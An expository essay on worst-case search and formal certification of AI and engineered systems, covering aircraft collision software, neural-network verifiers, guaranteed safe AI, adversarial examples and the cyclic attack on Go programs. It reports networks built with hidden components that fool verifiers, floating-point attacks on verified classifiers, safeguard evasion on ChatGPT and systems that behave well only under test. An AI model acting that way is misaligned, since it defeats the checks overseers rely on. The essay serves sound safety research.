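# Using worst-case search to discover hazards rather than to certify safety

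## Two uses of a search for the worst case

A worst-case search is an automated procedure that looks for inputs on which a system does as badly as possible by some score. Engineers run such searches on aircraft collision-avoidance software, self-driving cars and everyday programs such as image decoders. AI companies run them on language models, usually with another model writing the inputs, and call this automated red-teaming. The input a search finds has two possible uses. It is evidence of how bad the system's behaviour can get, which matters to anyone deciding whether to put the system into service. It can also help someone who examines the failure to recognise a kind of failure that nobody had listed. Most of the formal theory concerns the first use.

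### Bounds from below and from above

Let $X$ be the set of inputs under consideration and let $f(x)$ be a badness score, higher for worse behaviour. The worst case is

$$M = \max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

(strictly a supremum, if no single input attains the worst value).

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an aviation example that turns easily into such a score. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Write $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two separations in feet, and let $x$ be everything in the encounter that the software does not control, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres. Then take

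$$f(x) = \max_t \min\big(500 - d_h(t),\ 100 - d_v(t)\big).$$

The score is positive exactly when, at some time $t$, both separations are below their limits. (The survey has the opposite sign, so its searches minimise a measure of safety. Nothing hangs on this.)

Suppose a search finds an encounter in which the aircraft come within 300 feet horizontally and 60 feet vertically. At that moment the smaller of the two margins is 40, so $f(x) \geq 40$ and therefore $M \geq 40$. Any input that a search finds gives a lower bound on the worst case. More searching can raise the bound but never lower it, and no amount of searching can rule out another encounter that scores 90.

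A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with stated confidence, that a named property holds over a stated set or distribution of inputs. A proof that $f(x) \leq B$ for every $x$ in $X$ bounds the worst case from above, so $M \leq B$. With $B = -20$, for instance, the aircraft in every encounter in $X$ would at all times be at least 520 feet apart horizontally or 120 feet apart vertically. Such proofs need a model of the system's internals, and the methods that produce them often scale badly. The true worst case may also be well below the bound.

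Suppose a search tries 10,000 encounters without finding a collision, and the highest score is $-5$. This shows that $M \geq -5$, but that is true both of a system whose worst case is $-5$ and of one that would let the aircraft collide. The search has therefore produced no useful lower bound on $M$, and no upper bound at all.

Programmers know this point from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He supported this with the example of a computer at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody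 knew in advance which ones would come up. Testers could try a sample, but it might miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input in a finite set does prove the absence of bugs on that set. Dijkstra's argument was about mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, feeding in inputs and observing outputs, and he proposed looking at the structure inside.

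Random sampling offers another partial solution. Suppose a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from a fixed distribution and none of them fails. Corso and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to show that if the true failure probability were $p_0$ or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most $2e^{-2Np_0^2}$. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level by this formula takes about 18,400 runs without a failure. The formula is loose when failures are rare, and an exact binomial calculation requires only 299. The result is an upper bound on how often the system fails, and it does not change $M$. It also depends on independent draws, whereas a worst-case search chooses each input based on the result of the last one.

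A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system is safe, as people who run searches at scale acknowledge. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, contrasts a verifier with a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs. A verifier that finishes without finding a counterexample (a specific input on which the system fails) has covered all inputs, whereas a fuzzer can run for a year without finding a vulnerability that is there. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, write of red-teaming that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low".

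This limitation is serious for anyone who wants assurance, but much less so for someone looking for hazards to investigate, who relies on the other half of Dijkstra's remark. One genuine counterexample proves that a failure exists, however incomplete the search that found it. The difficulty is then working out what kind of failure the counterexample represents.

### Failures, failure types and hazards

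A specification is the written property that a system should satisfy, like the separation rule for the two aircraft. An oracle determines whether an output counts as a failure. It can be a crash detector, a checking program, or a judge model that reads a transcript. Böhme distinguishes the oracle from the part of a fuzzer that generates inputs. The distinction matters because even an excellent generator reveals no failures if the oracle misses the ones it triggers.

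Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the specification. Discovery needs a wider definition that counts each occurrence of unwanted behaviour as a failure, whether or not the specification forbids it. People write specifications, so they can be wrong or incomplete. In a textbook chapter on software testing, Pezze and Young include checking for discrepancies between the specification and what people actually need as part of validation.

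A failure, a failure type and a hazard are easy to confuse, and General Motors did so with serious consequences. In 2004, according to CBS News, a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on the company's test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. That stall was a failure, a single event in one car.

A failure type is a group of failures with a shared cause or description from which an engineer can predict them. In the Cobalt, the ignition switch turned too easily, so a knock from a knee or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position. Someone who knows this can predict which other cars will stall and can make one stall on purpose.

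The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. It gives the example of a chemical plant releasing toxic material, which is a hazard even if the wind carries the cloud away from everyone. For the Cobalt, the hazard was a moving car with its engine off and its airbags disabled, and the conditions that led to a loss were a tree or another vehicle in its path. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes as hazards, so the loose switch should be listed as a cause of this hazard, and there may be others.

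General Motors knew that the Cobalt could stall while being driven years before it recognised this as a safety hazard. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts that a quality manager on the Cobalt programme had a car stall while driving it and regarded this as a matter of convenience. The company later commissioned a report, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, which blames part of the delay on the staff's failure to understand "how the car was built". They had not realised that a stall on the road also switched off the airbags. The company admitted that the switches caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. To recognise the hazard, staff needed to know what else the ignition switch controlled, as well as that the car could stall.

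The word "hazard" has several senses, and the looser ones can mislead. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard in their glossary as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which would make the stall on the test track itself a hazard. The narrower sense is more useful to an engineer because it refers to a state that a design can exclude.

### Three established tasks and a missing one

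Corso and colleagues divide black-box safety validation into three tasks. Let $\tau$ be the score above which behaviour counts as a failure (zero in the aircraft example), and let $p(x)$ describe how likely each input is in real operation.

- *Falsification*: find any $x$ with $f(x) > \tau$.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all $x$ with $f(x) > \tau$, find the one that maximises $p(x)$.
- *Failure probability estimation*: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) > \tau\}\big]$, the share of inputs drawn from $p$ that fail.

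They do not include finding a kind of failure that nobody had listed. The survey mentions that falsification is useful for discovering "previously unknown failure modes" but does not discuss this further. *Algorithms for Validation*, a newer textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, shares three of its four authors with the survey. It likewise covers falsification and failure probability estimation, then formal methods.

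Discovery probably needs to be treated separately, because the other tasks only sometimes achieve it. A falsifier can stop at the first counterexample, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave other failures unexplored. Weighting the search by likelihood may well make this worse, since the most likely failure is often one that engineers already had in mind.

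A good estimate of the failure probability can still miss a new type of failure, although estimation looks more promising because the probability includes every failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a good estimate accomplishes all three tasks, because building it finds failures and the most likely of them is then easy to identify. But suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses. Of every 100 failures, 99 are of a familiar type and one is of a type nobody has seen. Leaving out the unfamiliar type would change $P_{\text{fail}}$ by 1%, which is well within the error of most estimates. Even a sampler that finds the unfamiliar type returns it as one more failing input. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, identifies this as a general weakness of black-box sampling, which produces example failures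 without any high-level description of them.

All three tasks contain $f$ and $\tau$, so someone has decided what counts as failure before the search starts. The survey's recipe follows this order. It defines a safety property and a cost function to guide the search, then chooses an algorithm and runs it. There still seem to be two ways such a search could produce a category that its designers did not already have.

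One way a search can discover a hazard is by reaching the outcome that $f$ measures through a route that the people who wrote $f$ did not picture. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a software lock on its thrust reversers, which slow the plane after touchdown and are dangerous in the air. The lock released only when signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicated a landing. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, the pilots could not engage the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end. Suppose we search simulated landings for the worst score. If $f$ measures how close the reversers come to deploying in mid-air, this landing gets an excellent score, so the search would pass over it. If $f$ instead measures how far past the end of the runway the aircraft stops, the landing scores very badly and the search can find it, even though the people who wrote $f$ may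 have been thinking only of worn brakes or a late touchdown.

The other way is for a person to read the output and notice something the score does not capture. Leveson and Thomas also describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed. An oracle that checked the device against its specification would have counted every one of these cases as a success, and a person would have had to read through the successes and notice that some happened on ferries.

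Both examples also depend on $X$. If the simulator has no standing water and the test set has no ferries, the search can't find either case, whatever the score.

A broader $f$ would narrow the gap but not close it. If a judge model flags anything a sensible person would mind, the stranded rental cars count as failures, and the search can find more hazards that nobody anticipated. Corso and colleagues accept that safety properties can be stated in natural language or through human preferences, which are highly expressive, though engineers often prefer formal languages because these are less ambiguous and quicker to evaluate numerically. But the judge can flag only what it has learned to recognize as a problem, and a flag on a transcript doesn't show whether the problem is new or a known one in different words. Human red teams have a similar limitation, even though they can work without a fixed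 target. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams may miss important classes of risk.

Discovery therefore requires several steps after the search. Someone has to check that each reported failure is real, because oracles can be wrong and simulators have quirks that no physical system shares. The next step is to sort the real failures into new types and repeats of known ones. Each new type then needs a hazard analysis, the step General Motors missed, to determine what state the failure puts the whole system in and what would have to be true of the surroundings for someone to get hurt. The last step is to estimate what remains unfound. For this, Böhme borrows from ecology the concept of discovery probability, the chance that the next test will show something not seen before.

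## What a certificate proves and what it leaves out

To prove that $f(x) \leq B$ for every input in a set, a verifier has to deal with infinitely many inputs at once. It does so by pushing whole ranges of values through the system instead of single inputs. The method is easy to follow by hand on a network with two neurons:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

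ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If $f$ is a badness score, the worst case $M$ is its maximum.

### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, so the first neuron's output lies in $[0, 2]$. The second neuron's output also lies in $[0, 2]$. Adding the two ranges gives $[0, 4]$, which proves that $f \leq 4$ everywhere.

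Only one of the neurons can be positive at a time, so $f = |x_1 + x_2|$ and the true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic gives 4 because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same sum. Reaching 4 would require that sum to be 2 and −2 at once. A search that tried $(0.9, 0.8)$ would find a score of 1.7. Together the two methods show that $1.7 \leq M \leq 4$.

Splitting the problem by the sign of $x_1 + x_2$ removes the slack. If $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$, the first neuron's output is in $[0, 2]$ and the second's is 0, so $f \leq 2$. If $x_1 + x_2 \leq 0$, the first neuron's output is 0 and the second's is in $[0, 2]$, so again $f \leq 2$. Every input falls under one of these cases, so $M \leq 2$.

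This is a small example of branch-and-bound verification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the method as dividing a problem recursively until methods that need little computation can settle each piece. Suppose the property is $f \leq 2.5$. The first bound, 4, is too high to prove it, but after one split both pieces have a bound of 2, which completes the proof. Now suppose the property is $f \leq 1.9$. Neither a bound of 2 nor a score of 1.7 settles whether it holds. If the verifier also tries the corner $(1, 1)$, it gets a score of 2 and can return that input as a counterexample. Many verifiers therefore include a search for counterexamples, and often run it first.

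The difficulty is the number of pieces, since a network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ sign patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Verifiers avoid most of these because many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input set and need no split. They also use tighter bounds than intervals give. On $[-2, 2]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is at most $1 + s/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$ is at most $1 - s/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $s$ and gives $f \leq 2$ without a split. The leading tools propagate linear bounds like these through the network and split only where the result is still too loose.

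### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical certificate and needs only the ability to run the network, so it suits networks too large for branch-and-bound. Take a classifier and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each number in the input. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever class the original classifier gives most often under this noise. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the input of Euclidean length less than

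$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. Moving the input a distance $r$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ each. At $r = 0.64$ this shift is 1.28, which in the worst case brings both probabilities to one half, and the top class could lose its lead. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly would alter each value by about 0.012, or 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

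A tester estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, say 99.9%. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so someone who deploys the original, which takes less compute to run, has no guarantee.

### From ACAS Xu to networks of 138 million parameters

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was an early test case for exact verification. One version uses 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each to choose turn advisories based on five numbers that describe the encounter. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and tried it on ten properties of these networks. One property is that when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Proof attempts took from seconds to days, and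 some never finished.

The same networks are now a routine benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a time limit of about two minutes per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

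The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, including image classifiers, malware detectors, aircraft controllers and networks that predict power flows in a grid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 16 for 2025. Of the 3,373 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and refuted 1,182. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the tool proved all 18 queries about it. Some of these allowed a change to a single pixel, and others small changes to all 150,528 input values.

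Parameter count does not predict difficulty well, however. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 queries on them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose a verifier that reports proofs of false claims. Training a network to be certifiable also lowers its accuracy. In another benchmark, a network trained to be certifiable against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value classified 57% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 35%.

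### Outside the property and the input set

Each of those queries consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that someone specified. The verifier can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time. None of these results can reveal a kind of failure that the query left out.

The ACAS Xu properties concern the network's scores at a single moment. Proving them doesn't show that a drone following the network's advisories for a minute will avoid another aircraft, which is one reason engineers stress-tested the related ACAS X in simulated encounters. The 2026 competition also included a new benchmark, named for monotonicity, with 50 queries on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools refuted every one. The older proofs hadn't ruled this out because they didn't address those queries.

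The stated inputs can be just as narrow. One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether they are human, and medical queries that call for caution. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to map the versions to points in a 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The winning tools proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. A proof covers every point in the box, but not rewordings that land outside it. It also doesn't cover the language model that produces the points.

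A verifier could have proved that the anti-theft device on the Washington rental cars met its specification, and the cars would still have blocked the ferries.

### The verified network and the deployed one

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions can also change the answer, and that order varies between chips and software libraries.

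Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these errors into an attack on image classifiers checked by a verifier called MIPVerify. They first dimmed an image until the verifier reported it safe but reported a version darker by less than one part in ten million as unsafe. They then had the verifier find the permitted variation of the safe image that came closest to being misclassified. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that variation, running the real program each time, until the program misclassified it. This produced misclassified images that the verifier had ruled out.

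Such images lie extremely close to the boundary between two classes. Ordinary images rarely do, and requiring the proof to hold with a small margin would probably protect against rounding errors of this size. Szász and colleagues describe a more serious problem, in which an attacker supplies the network. They built networks with hidden components that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still be analysing a different mathematical object from the deployed program. Both papers suggest networks that use integer or fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution.

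Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues report at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query, so when tools disagree, they reject a reported proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In practice, then, a certificate is often checked by searching for a counterexample. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

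### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, make the most ambitious case for certification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of powerful AI should have to demonstrate its safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing isn't enough to do this. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's underlying model for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

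One scale ranks verification methods from 0 to 10. Black-box automated red-teaming is at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a tester can bound how much of the space a finite search has left uncovered. A search's archive can supply such a bound under some assumptions. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Such a proof can cover what happens to people as well as what the network outputs, which goes well beyond the robustness queries in VNN-COMP.

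The obvious objection is that this moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of it. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm, which is vague at the edges, and a detailed model of what people do with advice. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that accurate prediction doesn't make a learned world model safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

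One reply is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1 - \epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand. The guarantee is valid, but it depends on $\epsilon$, which someone has to justify. This is hardest for effects that the modellers never considered.

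Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because an AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. A model good enough for an AI to plan with may also be impossible for humans to audit. Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and engineers can monitor explicit assumptions while the system runs.

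By 2026 the clearest successes were in software, where people can write precise specifications. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had funded a programme led by Dalrymple that set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical domains (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). In late 2025 the programme turned away from its planned machine-learning strand and put more effort into tools for building models and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. ARIA (2025) explains the choice of critical infrastructure by citing HACMS, an earlier American military research programme which showed that formally verified software could be made meaningfully secure.

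AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was written with Claude in two months. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't define harm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, but presents this as a research direction.

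### What failed proofs can expose

Attempts at certification can also uncover hazards, mostly when they fail. Anthropic's project found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Refuting a property produces a counterexample, which an engineer can investigate like any other failure. Writing a specification can help too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, and each case would reveal a choice that the specification writers hadn't realized they were making.

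VNN-COMP's organisers found an assumption of this kind in their own rules. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small numerical tolerance. The organisers realised that one tool could therefore prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required every counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. They also stopped treating a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof if it passed the output test only within a tolerance.

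A proof can also expose an assumption about the physical world that a search would miss. In the case of the aircraft whose thrust reversers stayed locked on a flooded runway, an engineer trying to prove that the reversers are available whenever the plane has landed would need a premise such as "after touchdown, the wheels spin". The engineer would discover this even if nobody had thought to put standing water in the simulator, but someone would still have to read the premise and think of hydroplaning. If the engineer had already built spinning wheels into the world model, the proof would succeed and the premise would go unnoticed.

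## Cases in which a search exposed an unlisted kind of failure

Researchers have documented three searches in enough detail to trace each one from the score it optimised to the kind of failure that people eventually recognised. The searches tested image classifiers, Go-playing programs, and the aircraft collision-avoidance software ACAS X.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

In 2013 people who trained image classifiers generally assumed that a change too small to see would not affect the classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and pick a wrong label $l$. They looked for the change $r$ that solves

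$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $F$ is the label the network gives. This turns the usual worst-case search around, since it fixes the failure and looks for the closest input that produces it. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they minimised $c\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r, l)$, which combines the size of the change with the network's error on the wrong label. They then adjusted $c$ to get the smallest change that still worked.

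"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The search found such a change for every image tried, on every network. For AlexNet, a photo classifier, the change averaged 0.0065 over 64 photos, which is less than two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel values. The paper calls the altered images adversarial examples.

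The team recognised a type of failure, rather than isolated mistakes, because the failures carried over to other networks. In one test on handwritten digits, they made changes averaging 0.065 per pixel to fool one network, and a smaller network then misclassified 20.3% of the altered images. Random noise of size 0.1, a larger change, caused the smaller network no errors. Examples also carried over to networks trained on a separate half of the data. The failures therefore didn't come from the quirks of one training run, and someone who had found them in one network could predict some of another's.

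Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a single linear unit has 150,528 inputs, as many as a standard colour photo has values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each input by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 / 255 \approx 5.9$. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, most of the shifts cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.015. This would explain why years of testing with noisy images had not revealed the problem. They also gave a much faster way to generate adversarial examples, and trained a digit classifier on them to lower its error rate.

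### Noise or real features

This left open whether the tiny changes meant anything. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they do. Images may contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. With two classes, $y = \pm 1$, a pattern detector $g$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$. It is also non-robust if an attacker can make this average negative using only small changes $\delta$, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y\,g(x+\delta)] < 0$. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network will use such patterns whenever they help. (The paper credits the discovery of adversarial examples to both Szegedy's team and a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues on evading classifiers.)

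The researchers' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

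If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful. But it scored 43.7% when the wrong class depended on the true one by a fixed rule, even though everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the network scored 63.3%. The hypothesis also explains why the failures carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns.

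Several researchers replied. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the attack can add faint traces of ordinary, visible features to the pictures, and that these traces could explain at least a quarter of the accuracy in the random version. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because its ordinary features would lead a model to the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack that searches for changes that fool one network while ten others keep giving the right answer. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A network trained on relabelled pictures from this attack scored 2.5% on ordinary pictures, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack in the same setup. So there are also adversarial examples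 that exploit only the errors of a single network.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claimed that fixing bugs won't remove every adversarial example, because some come from patterns that make the network more accurate. That narrower claim seems right, and it affects how to repair a network. Less overfitting might remove a bug, but removing a useful pattern requires deliberately training the network to ignore it.

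The dispute has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test, requiring that a useful feature also let a network learn good general representations of images, and concludes that non-robust features are not real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Theorists are still trying to explain why such small changes are enough to cause errors, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

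Szegedy and colleagues had defined this type of failure by description, as a tiny change to an input that leads to a wrong label. Six years passed before anyone showed that failures fitting this description had at least two different causes. According to Nakkiran, whether a search finds features or bugs "depends on how you find them".

### The cyclic attack on Go programs

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains why its researchers chose Go to test whether failures like these stem from limited ability and will disappear as systems improve. The best Go programs are far better than any human, are built solely to withstand an opponent, and look ahead before they move.

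Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally improve by playing themselves and learning from both sides' moves. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

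The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. A Go player could fairly call this a technicality. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. After that, the team reran the search against the patched program.

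The second adversary won in a different way, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't save it despite having many chances to. KataGo's network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

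KataGo's strength depends on how many continuations, called visits, it simulates before each move. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary found by the search beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays badly and loses to amateurs. It must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. If it had beaten everyone, the search might simply have produced a stronger Go player.

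Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more leading programs.

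Pelrine could also beat a different program, Leela Zero, against which the adversary won only 6.1% of its games. In those games the adversary's look-ahead still predicted KataGo's moves, while Pelrine had learned what the failures had in common. A description of the weakness was therefore more useful against a new system than the program that had found it.

Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to have some weaknesses, since Go is too large a game to play perfectly. But as far as they know, nobody had exploited this one, even though professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019.

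### Defences against a renewed search

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate gradually fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against a defended version, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

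*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the other two alternated attack and training for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a new adversary against each finished defence.

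| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 42% | 65,536 |
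| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

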